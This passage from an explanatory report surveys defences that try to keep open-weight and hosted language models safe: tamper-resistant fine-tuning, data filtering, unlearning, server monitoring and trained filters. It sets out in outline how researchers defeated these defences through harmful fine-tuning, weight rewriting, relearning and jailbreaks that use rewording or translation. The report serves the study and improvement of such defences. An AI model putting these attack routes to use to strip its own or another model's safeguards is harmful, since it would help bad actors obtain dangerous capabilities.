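$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's prediction loss on harmful answers, and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is its loss on refusals of the same requests. $g_h$ is the gradient of the harmful loss, $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss on ordinary useful examples, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The last fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. Training pushes it toward its minimum of −1, where the gradients are exactly opposite.

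Suppose a model has only two weights and that $g_h = (3, 4)$. A small step of fine-tuning on harmful answers changes the weights by $-0.01 \times (3, 4) = (-0.03, -0.04)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the harmful loss by $3 \times 0.03 + 4 \times 0.04 = 0.25$. The effect on useful tasks depends on $g_u$:

| Gradient for useful tasks | Cosine similarity | Change in the loss on useful tasks |
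|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.24 (the model improves) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | +0.24 (the model gets worse) |

In the last row, the attacker can gain almost no harmfulness without losing competence. The two goals are not perfectly opposed, so some direction still lowers both losses, but progress along it is much slower.

A short attack might not do enough damage to ruin the model. The first term of the loss therefore makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more steps, and each step damages the model further. The second term keeps the model stable. Without it, the defended model did little better than guessing even before an attack. When Wang and colleagues left out the gradient term instead, attacks barely affected general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the self-destruction.

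Calculating exactly how the cosine similarity changes with the weights would take far too much compute for a large model, so SEAM estimates it by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

The defence lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful content and attacked the model with seven others. The table shows harmfulness, as rated by a classifier, and the average score on the general tests, both in percent.

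| Strength of the attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the SEAM model scoring close to chance, but the weakest attack narrowly succeeded. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%. They leave open how SEAM would fare against someone who tries to preserve the model's abilities during harmful training, and they tested no model with more than 8 billion weights.

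### Circuit breakers and Booster

The circuit breaker method trains a model until its activations on harmful inputs lie at right angles to the original model's, which disrupts the computation that would normally produce a harmful answer. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, this hardly affected ordinary conversation, which scored 8.0 out of 10 with circuit breakers and 8.1 without. The model with circuit breakers resisted hostile prompts before tampering, but afterwards these prompts succeeded in 84.8% of cases, more often than against the ordinary model.

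Booster simulates an attack during training, as TAR does, but only one step of it. It penalises the model in proportion to how much that step lowers the loss on harmful answers. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, for example, the penalty is 0.4 times a constant. The trained model therefore learns little from harmful examples at first. The penalty does not cover later steps of an attack, such as the hundredth, by which time the weights may be quite different.

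### Tests by other researchers

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. However, even before tampering, the TAR model answered about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Misformatted answers accounted for eight points of this loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Some of the drop in harmfulness may therefore come from worse answers rather than firmer refusals.

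CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, preserved the model's knowledge score and gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning. After such fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. CRL made no difference against malicious tampering, after which the average was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster and three others changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, roughly the level of guessing, and their harmfulness scores after tampering were still at least 0.70.

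Several of these defences were designed for milder attacks, so the team also tested a weak attack, with only 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. They adjusted Booster to resist it, then searched again for the most damaging attack within these limits. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A variant of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82, and every defence in the study failed.

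Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences, including Booster but not TAR or SEAM, to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples, three times over. Like Dahlgren and Muhamed, they measured the models throughout the run. Harmfulness was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs on defended models, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. With the most aggressive training, the defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

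The count of 72 makes the defences look more alike than they were, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness below 0.07 in every run, but it also lowered the model's starting general score from 0.66 to 0.43. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness rise, but the most aggressive training also cut the general score to about 0.26, leaving the attacker with a nearly useless model.

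Kuo, Smith and Yadav got past TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), with success rates of 16% to 96%. They proposed a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates a direct edit to the weights and trains the edited model to assign low probability to harmful answers. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of such an edit from 93% to 49%. Combining ART with SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and combining it with TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. ART alone also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

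The same study includes an independent test of fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time against the undefended model, 73.4% against SEAM and 50.4% against TAR. ART by itself did not help in this test, but combining it with TAR lowered the rate to 43.0%. The success rate alone doesn't show whether SEAM's self-destruction worked. Kuo and colleagues also found larger drops in capability before any attack than SEAM's developers had reported: MMLU scores fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR.

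### How thousands of steps became several hundred

According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. An earlier version of the TAR paper, for example, claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

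*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) explains much of the gap. Qi and colleagues retested the published TAR model and a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers said their defences could handle, but small changes to the tests overturned the results.

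One such change was the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original test used a fixed order, so repeating it would always give the same outcome. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, repeated the attack five times, and found that the random order alone could make the defence fail. TAR had the same weakness. The results also changed with the software that ran the training, with slightly different training schedules, and with the wording of the test questions.

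This sensitivity makes a defence much easier to break than its average result suggests. If a defence holds in nine out of ten independent runs, a developer who tests it once will probably report that it works, but an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of breaking it.

Developers also tend to test their defences on attacks similar to those used in training. TAR was trained against 64-step attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues found it less reliable against some learning rates outside its training range and against methods that train only a few added weights. They also added some of their test attacks during development, after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means the final test partly used attacks that TAR had already been revised to resist.

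Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, which they compare to ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify the kinds of tampering, the amount of training and the number of attempts, rather than just saying that the model "resists fine-tuning".

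### Accidents and low-effort misuse

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own product usually stops once the model does its job, so it needs good average protection more than worst-case protection. CRL's gain after harmless fine-tuning is useful to such a company. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B with 2% harmful examples is useful too, because that share could easily slip into a large set of customer conversations.

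SEAM also did well in a test of this kind. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions, after replacing a fifth of them with harmful examples. The undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6%, while the SEAM model's reached only 9.5%, and the SEAM model's general score barely changed. A company with contaminated data would have kept a working model and most of its refusals.

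The same defences can also stop someone who tries a standard recipe once and gives up, but only until somebody else publishes an altered copy. Publication doesn't undo the protection against accidental loss of refusals, because a company that wants a safe model has no use for the altered copy. Defences that last a few hundred training steps could also help developers that fine-tune hosted models for customers, because those developers can limit how long the training runs.

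### Longer and more varied rehearsals

If a defence fails because the real attack goes on longer than the rehearsal, an obvious remedy is to rehearse for longer. With TAR this quickly becomes expensive, because it simulates a new attack for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a long attack and reuses the result for many updates. Its loss is

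$$
L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)
$$

where $\delta$ is the total change that the simulated attack made to the weights, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the prediction loss on safe answers. The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances safety after the attack against safety before it. Suppose a developer wants to make 1,000 updates and rehearse 500 steps of attack. Simulating a new attack each time would take 500,000 steps, while reusing each one for 50 updates would take 10,000.

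The paper's mathematical analysis supports longer rehearsals, within limits. It gives an upper bound on the error in the defence's training signal. One part of the bound grows with the gap between the rehearsed attack and the real one, and another grows with the length of the real attack, even if the rehearsal matches it exactly. The bound does not prove that long attacks will succeed, but it does not guarantee that the defence will withstand them.

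The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on one set of harmful requests after tampering with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The rows are three collections of harmful training data.

| Data used for tampering | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 57.4 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 68.2 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 77.7 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

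PATCHER did much better than the other methods against BeaverTails but only slightly better against Toxic-DPO, so its protection depends heavily on the attacker's data. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training, unlike in the tests on larger Llama models. It may work poorly on small models, or it may have needed different settings. PATCHER's figures need independent confirmation, given how the early claims for TAR and RepNoise fared.

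Casper and colleagues suggest training models against a wider range of attacks, since each existing defence trains against only a narrow class. They also suggest doing this training for much longer, or during the model's main training. But they think methods applied after the main training may have fundamental limits, because some knowledge may be too deeply embedded for later training to remove or make inaccessible.

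## Keeping the ability out of the model

The defences in the previous section leave unwanted knowledge in the model and try to make it hard to use. A developer can instead try to release a model that doesn't have the knowledge. Data filtering leaves material out of the main training data, so that the model never learns it. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Suppression trains the model against a subject at intervals during the main training.

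Unlearning is the cheapest of these methods because it works on a finished model. Filtering and suppression require the developer to decide what knowledge to exclude before the main training, and a mistake can mean paying to repeat that training.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first had another model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two. This step cleared about 92% of the documents and took almost no computing. In the full pipeline, a small classifier read the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the hazardous topics. The filtering used less than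 1% of the computing that went into training the model.

The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents, such as a page about washing hands that mentions pathogens twice. The strict filter skipped this step and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A weaker version used the classifier on that final set and removed only 5.0% of it. All the models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, so any gap in a filtered model's knowledge was not simply due to training on less text.

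The team tested for ignorance using the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Always picking the longest answer got 46% of them right, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a second format for the 1,076 WMDP questions that suited it, scoring each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

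The filtered models did no better than chance in this second format. They scored above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and adding circuit breakers, which scramble a finished model's activations on harmful text, lowered those scores further. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no net loss outside biology.

Filtering withstood tampering much better than circuit breakers did. When the team fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own product therefore doesn't risk restoring that knowledge by accident.

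O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, using rewritten versions of the hazardous documents. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These were weak models by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half of the standard WMDP biology questions, and did not train any of the models to hold a conversation.

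### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter can discard a whole article on indoor farming because one sentence mentions food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

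With the placeholder, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, but none noticeable in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure describes how far behind the model is at release. It does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work, because someone who fine-tunes the model can train it on medical text alone.

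A threshold sets how strict the filter is, and Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters removed more medical knowledge but also made the models worse at everything else, though this loss was smaller in larger models. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added errors, even a small increase made the filter noticeably less effective.

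After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, despite its lack of medical knowledge, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with placeholders only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. This would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily make them refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

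### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with two collections of text, a forget set on the subject to remove and a retain set on what the model should keep. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that someone has to identify the unwanted knowledge and write it up as data before any method can remove it. The ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this exact unlearning and considers it infeasible for large language models, so developers use approximations.

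The simplest approximation runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$
L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)
$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary prediction losses. Because of the minus sign, minimizing $L$ makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting other data. If the constant $\alpha$ is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the model forgets little. Another common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random pattern and keeps its activations on other data close to their original values.

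*K-Bench* (2026) also counts some methods as unlearning even though they alter the input, the activations or the output rather than the weights. In an open-weight model, these methods have the same drawback as a filter, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information it was meant to forget when someone rephrases the question or sets up a role-play. It is harder to tell whether knowledge that these prompts don't recover is gone.

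### Deleted or dormant

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to forget is a poor test of whether they were removed, because the training could simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After making the model unlearn all of them, they retrained it on four fifths and tested it on the last fifth. Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 does not help the model guess the year of some other event, so if it gets that year right again, the knowledge must have still been in its weights.

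They express the result as

$$
\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}
$$

where both accuracies are for the held-back fifth. For facts that Llama 3 8B had picked up in its main training, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested, provided that the unlearning had cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on other material.

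The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success, because guessing also scores points. If the original model gets 65% of four-choice questions right, a model that had forgotten everything would still get 25%, for a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing back to the original, so the attack still recovers most of the knowledge.

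Deeb and Roger also found that facts a model learned in brief fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from its main training. Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a model biographies of invented people and then trying to remove them. These tests probably make unlearning methods look more effective than they are.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the model's activations. On a given subject, most of the variation in activations lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share, and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of minor ones. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. So does retraining, which is why it reverses the change so quickly. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction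 $k$ is approximately

$$
1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}
$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a constant. Take a dominant direction for which $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ has reached 3. Retraining has then undone 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the exponent is only 0.03, and retraining has undone 3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues measured recovery of more than 90% along many of the dominant directions.

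Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions and concentrates on the others. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on some questions and tests it on the rest. The table shows the results, in percent, for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR removes the most widely shared patterns from each training update.

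| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12 points, and the cybersecurity knowledge came back almost completely. The best combination ended not far above the 25% expected from guessing, with hardly any loss elsewhere. But adding only MCU to RMU made almost no difference, so much of the improvement came from the methods MCU was combined with. The developers also ran these tests themselves. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports partial success, with a method that slowed relearning more than the usual ones but did not match a model retrained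 without the data.

### DETER: suppression during the main training

If unlearning comes too late in a finished model, a developer could start it during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They ranked the training documents by medical content and removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they ran one step in reverse to raise the model's loss on the most medical of the removed documents. Reverse steps tend to damage a finished model's general abilities, but here the ordinary training that followed each one could repair the damage.

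To measure tamper resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The table shows the results for models with about one billion weights. The last three columns compare each model's pre-tampering loss to the unfiltered model's loss, so a higher number means the model contains less knowledge.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
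|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

Before tampering, the model treated with RMU appeared to have the least medical knowledge, but it recovered after one-fourteenth of the fine-tuning that the DETER model needed. A model's apparent lack of knowledge at release is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression will last. Glarou and Jaggi saw an extreme case of this when they let the two kinds of training share the running averages that guide each weight update. Suppression then appeared far stronger, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the damage to the model's knowledge of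 biology was many times greater.

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion, though the team used a weaker setting for the largest model. The developer also has to choose when in training to start DETER. Starting later gave more resistance but usually did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, and the gain in resistance was smaller in larger models.

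The protection is weak in absolute terms, and every method in the study eventually failed. Two million tokens is roughly the text of twenty novels, or 0.01% of the model's main training data.

Filtering held out for only 100,000 tokens here, compared with up to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a small, lightly trained model could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered twin, and a model can get much of the way there by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, which take longer to learn. At the end of the longest run, the DETER model was still further behind the unfiltered model on medical exam questions than the document-filtered model was, although the token-filtered model had by then drawn level with it.

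### The price of putting knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing. Finding data to train on may be harder. The WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble.

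That obstacle disappears when the data are public, as they are for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a language model is trained on words. They left viral proteins out of the training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. The effect grew with the size of the model but was uneven across viruses. In one version of the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the loss.

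Removing more data brought diminishing returns. In a model with 650 million weights, leaving all viral proteins and their close relatives out of the training data removed 42 times as many entries as leaving out just those of viruses that infect humans, but it raised the prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance at every size, and cost at most about $80 in computing for the largest model. Larger models cost more to restore, so the price might become an obstacle for much bigger ones. For now, filtering a protein model protects little unless somebody also controls access to the data.

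### No guarantee from missing information

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers cannot guarantee tamper resistance by proving that a model contains no information about a subject. Such a guarantee would state that nobody can restore an ability in fewer than a certain number of training steps.

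Their simplest counterexample is a model with a single weight, $a$. The input $x$ is either −1 or +1, the right answer is $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$, it outputs 0 whatever the input, so its output contains no information about the right answer. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and makes every answer right.

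Rosati and colleagues also retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Someone with a model's weights can rewrite them so that its answers stay the same but later training changes it faster or slower. After a short round of training on hazardous-biology questions, the unfiltered model got 60.0% of unseen questions right and the strictly filtered one 45.3%. The filtered model reached 54.0% when the team rewrote it to learn faster, while the unfiltered model reached only 42.7% when rewritten to learn more slowly, below the filtered model's original score.

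They conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written. That goes further than their evidence. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the questions it was trained on, which it could have memorised, but remained six points behind on unseen ones. With three runs per model, that gap could be real or due to chance. The training also lasted only 293 steps. Elsewhere in the paper they claim, more cautiously, that their result limits what a developer can guarantee and that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. Testers should at least include this kind of rewriting among their attacks.

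### Knowledge from outside the model

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary, but models with circuit breakers did not, so the two defences complement each other. No defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the summaries.

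This weakness is less serious when the user has to find the material, because someone who can find it can also read it. It is more serious when the model has a search tool, because filtering the training data does not stop the model from finding, combining and explaining sources that the user would not have understood.

Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn a filtered subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that contained a few French phrases. A very capable model might likewise piece together a subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the request. In their own experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest was tiny by today's standards.

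### Overlapping knowledge and general skills

Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison made the models worse at biology, although the aim was to preserve that knowledge. The same would happen to a chemistry model that had to know about medicines but not poisons. Part of the problem is that classifiers sort text by topic. The developer wants to remove any text that makes the model better at a dangerous task, and some of that text may be about other topics.

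Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which developers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, while insulting people or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a small model. Training on safe text alone did not preserve the model's refusals when its refusal direction was suppressed, but combining several changes to the data mostly did.

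General skills are probably the hardest to keep out of a model. A developer can remove papers on a particular biological virus from the training data, but writing malicious software takes ordinary programming skill, and running a scam takes ordinary persuasion. A model trained without everything that teaches those skills would lack much of what customers pay for.

### Books and artworks

The exact wording of a novel is almost ideal for filtering out of training data. A developer can search for the text itself instead of training a classifier to recognise a topic, and removing one novel should barely affect what the model can do. If the filter removes every copy, fine-tuning on another author's books cannot bring the text back, because the model never learned it. The model would still learn the plot from reviews and summaries, which copyright generally allows. In practice, it is difficult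 to find all the copies, including long excerpts on fan sites and versions with different punctuation.

The weakness that matters most for hazardous biology hardly matters here. A user who pastes a chapter into a request already has the chapter.

Unlearning is more tempting for books, because authors usually complain after the model is finished. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers already use it to reduce word-for-word copying, though the supposedly forgotten knowledge can often be recovered. An auditor could apply Deeb and Roger's test by retraining the model on half of a book's chapters and checking whether it reproduces the others. A long match would show that the text had stayed in the weights. A developer that had only hidden the book might be no better off in a court that treats memorised text as a copy,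 as the one in Munich did.

An artist's style is more like a general skill, because many other people's pictures contain elements of it. Developers have tried to erase styles from trained image generators, but this is a form of unlearning and has proved about as reversible as other forms. Someone with the weights can also teach a filtered model the style from a few pictures, which are usually easier to find than a dataset on dangerous biology.

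## Guarding a model that stays on the developer's servers

Removing knowledge makes the most sense for open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model controls the weights, so it can leave knowledge of infectious diseases in the model for customers who need it and try to stop everyone else from misusing it. Users can send requests and read the answers but have no direct access to the weights, so they cannot abliterate the model, and they can fine-tune it only if the developer sells that as a service. Most users trying to get past the guardrails therefore have to use jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging requests so that the model doesn't refuse them.

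### What control of the servers allows

Every request passes through the developer's computers, so users cannot turn off the filters. The developer can also see what each account sends, including the many failed attempts people usually make before they find a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop that user from opening new ones.

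Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single request would, such as a month of questions that together outline a project. But it often detects misuse only after the model has answered, and it requires the developer to keep customers' data. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 so that it can study and fix jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy harms the company's relations with customers.

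The developer can also withdraw a hosted model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The order took effect within hours, which would not have been possible for an open-weight model.

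### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces the failures of safety training to two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions but also to refuse some of them, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Suppose a book-club assistant has a rule against revealing endings, and a user asks for a one-sentence summary of every chapter. The model has had a lot of practice with instructions like this, but the last chapter contains the ending. It may give the ending away even though it has learned the rule, because the instruction outweighs the rule.

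The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where safety training does not cover everything the model can do. Suppose the developer taught the assistant its rule with examples in English. The model also learned Welsh in its main training, so a member who asks in Welsh how the novel ends may get an answer. Olmo-3.1-32B had a gap of this kind, refusing harmful requests more reliably in English than in translation.

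More refusal training does not resolve the conflict between objectives, since it tends to make the model refuse more harmless requests too. The gap in safety training's coverage grows whenever the model gains an ability that the safety examples leave out. The paper therefore argues that making models larger will not by itself solve either problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

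A separate filter mostly avoids competing objectives, because it only scores text and doesn't also have to produce helpful answers. It can still have gaps in coverage. A filter trained on English examples may miss a harmful request in Welsh that the model can answer.

### Training a filter from written rules

To improve the filter's coverage, Anthropic had language models write its training data. The method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted categories include acquiring and purifying certain chemicals and scaling up their production, while the permitted ones include listing common medicines and explaining school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the filter would probably learn to block chemistry in general.

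A model without refusal training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To widen coverage, the team translates, rephrases or disguises each example to make variants. They also have a language model invent new attacks based on descriptions of known ones, and they add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than from users. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data in the same way.

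With this data the team fine-tuned two language models as filters. The input filter reads the request and can block it before the model starts to answer. The output filter scores the answer after every token and can stop it halfway, so the service can show users the text as the model writes it. The output filter's loss is

$$
L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_k + (1-y)\log(1-p_k)\,\big]
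$$

where $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and $p_k$ is the filter's estimate, after reading $k$ tokens, that $y$ is 1. $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the training stable, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Take a harmful answer of only four tokens:

| Tokens read | Estimate that the answer is harmful | Addition to the loss |
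|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the developer sets the threshold at 0.6, the service stops the answer at the third token. More than half of the loss comes from the first token, although one token isn't enough to tell how the answer will continue. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer, because the service cannot undo a decision to stop.

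### Blocked attacks, wrong refusals and cost

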